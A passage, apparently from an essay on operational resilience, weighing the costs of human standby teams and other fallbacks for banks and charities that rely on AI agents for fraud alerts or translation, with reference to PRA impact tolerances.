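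Supervision partly corrects for this. A UK bank has to keep its important business services within their tolerances even if, by its own break-even calculation, the fallback isn't worth buying. The PRA lets firms weigh the costs and benefits of different ways to keep cloud services running, as long as they take account of risks to financial stability. The calculation is therefore most useful for choosing between fallbacks that would each meet the tolerance, or for services that aren't important enough to have a tolerance.

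A standby can also save money when nothing goes wrong, by giving the bank bargaining power. Suppose leaving the provider would cost £6 million. On a three-year contract, the provider could raise its price by almost £2 million a year before the bank would save anything by leaving. If a tested standby reduces the cost of leaving to £1.5 million, the provider could raise its price by less than £500,000 a year. The difference could cover up to three-quarters of the standby's cost. The bank gains this only if the provider would otherwise have raised its price that far and believes the bank could leave.

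### Does a standby cancel the savings?

The most serious objection is that a full standby defeats the purpose of having an agent. A full standby for the fraud agent would need 400 people on duty each day, or 560 staff once days off are included. At £40,000 each, they would cost £22.4 million a year. A bank that kept them all would save nothing and would pay for the agent as well.

The standby may also be less safe than the agent. Suppose the agent makes mistakes in 1% of cases and out-of-practice investigators make them in 3%. If a false alarm moves 1,200 alerts a day to the investigators for ten days, they will make about 240 more mistakes than the agent would have. At the same error rates, even routine practice on 200 alerts a day would expose customers to about four extra mistakes daily, unless someone catches them in time.

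The cost argument is right about a full standby, but few organisations need one. In the backlog example, 120 people with up-to-date skills could handle the urgent alerts. They would practise one day in six, which takes the time of about 28 full-time staff and costs roughly £1.1 million a year, a twentieth of the full team's cost. The rest of the time they would do other jobs, and the bank must accept that this other work will stop during an emergency. Croy's compromise leads to much the same arrangement, with most of the work going to the more efficient system and some staying with one that is easier to correct.

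The safety argument matters more when the agent still works and the bank only suspects a fault than when the agent is gone and the only alternative to a weaker fallback is nothing. When it only suspects a fault, the bank should move the fewest alerts that will contain the possible harm, and move them back promptly if there turns out to be no fault.

Several banks could also share a standby. Ten banks could each pay a tenth of the cost of one pool of 120 investigators. The pool would work well if one bank's agent developed a fault of its own. But if all ten used the same provider and it collapsed, each bank would get 12 investigators, enough for only a tenth of its urgent alerts. To prepare for a common failure, the banks would need a larger pool, which would reduce their savings, or an agreement on whose alerts come first.

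### What if no exit is feasible?

Sometimes no affordable fallback will be fast enough to fit within the tolerance. The bank can't solve this by setting a longer tolerance, because the PRA ties the limit to the point at which further disruption would endanger the firm's safety and soundness or, for some firms, UK financial stability. That point doesn't depend on how long the fallback takes.

The bank can instead limit what the agent does. It could let the agent recommend card blocks but leave the decision to investigators, or give it only the alerts that can safely wait several days. It could also cap the agent's share of urgent alerts at the number the bank's staff could take back. Each limit gives up some savings but reduces the loss of the agent to an inconvenience. The limits needn't be permanent, since a new supplier or a better standby model might make a wider role safe next year.

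An organisation outside these rules, or a bank with a less important service, may reasonably decide to accept the dependence. For example, a small charity might use an agent to translate advice for refugees into thirty languages. It could never afford thirty translators on standby. If the agent disappeared, the charity would return to the three languages its staff speak, which is all it offered before. Refusing the agent for lack of an exit would deprive people of help now to spare them a possible loss later. The case for accepting the dependence would be weaker if other charities had closed their own translation services because this one existed, since losing the agent would then leave its clients worse off than before.

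To accept a dependence openly, an organisation writes down which service would stop, for how long and who would be hurt, and its board or trustees sign that record. They should also tell the people who rely on the service, so that those people can make their own arrangements, and set a date to look for alternatives again. The charity's trustees might decide that clients with urgent legal deadlines should always have a human interpreter's phone number.
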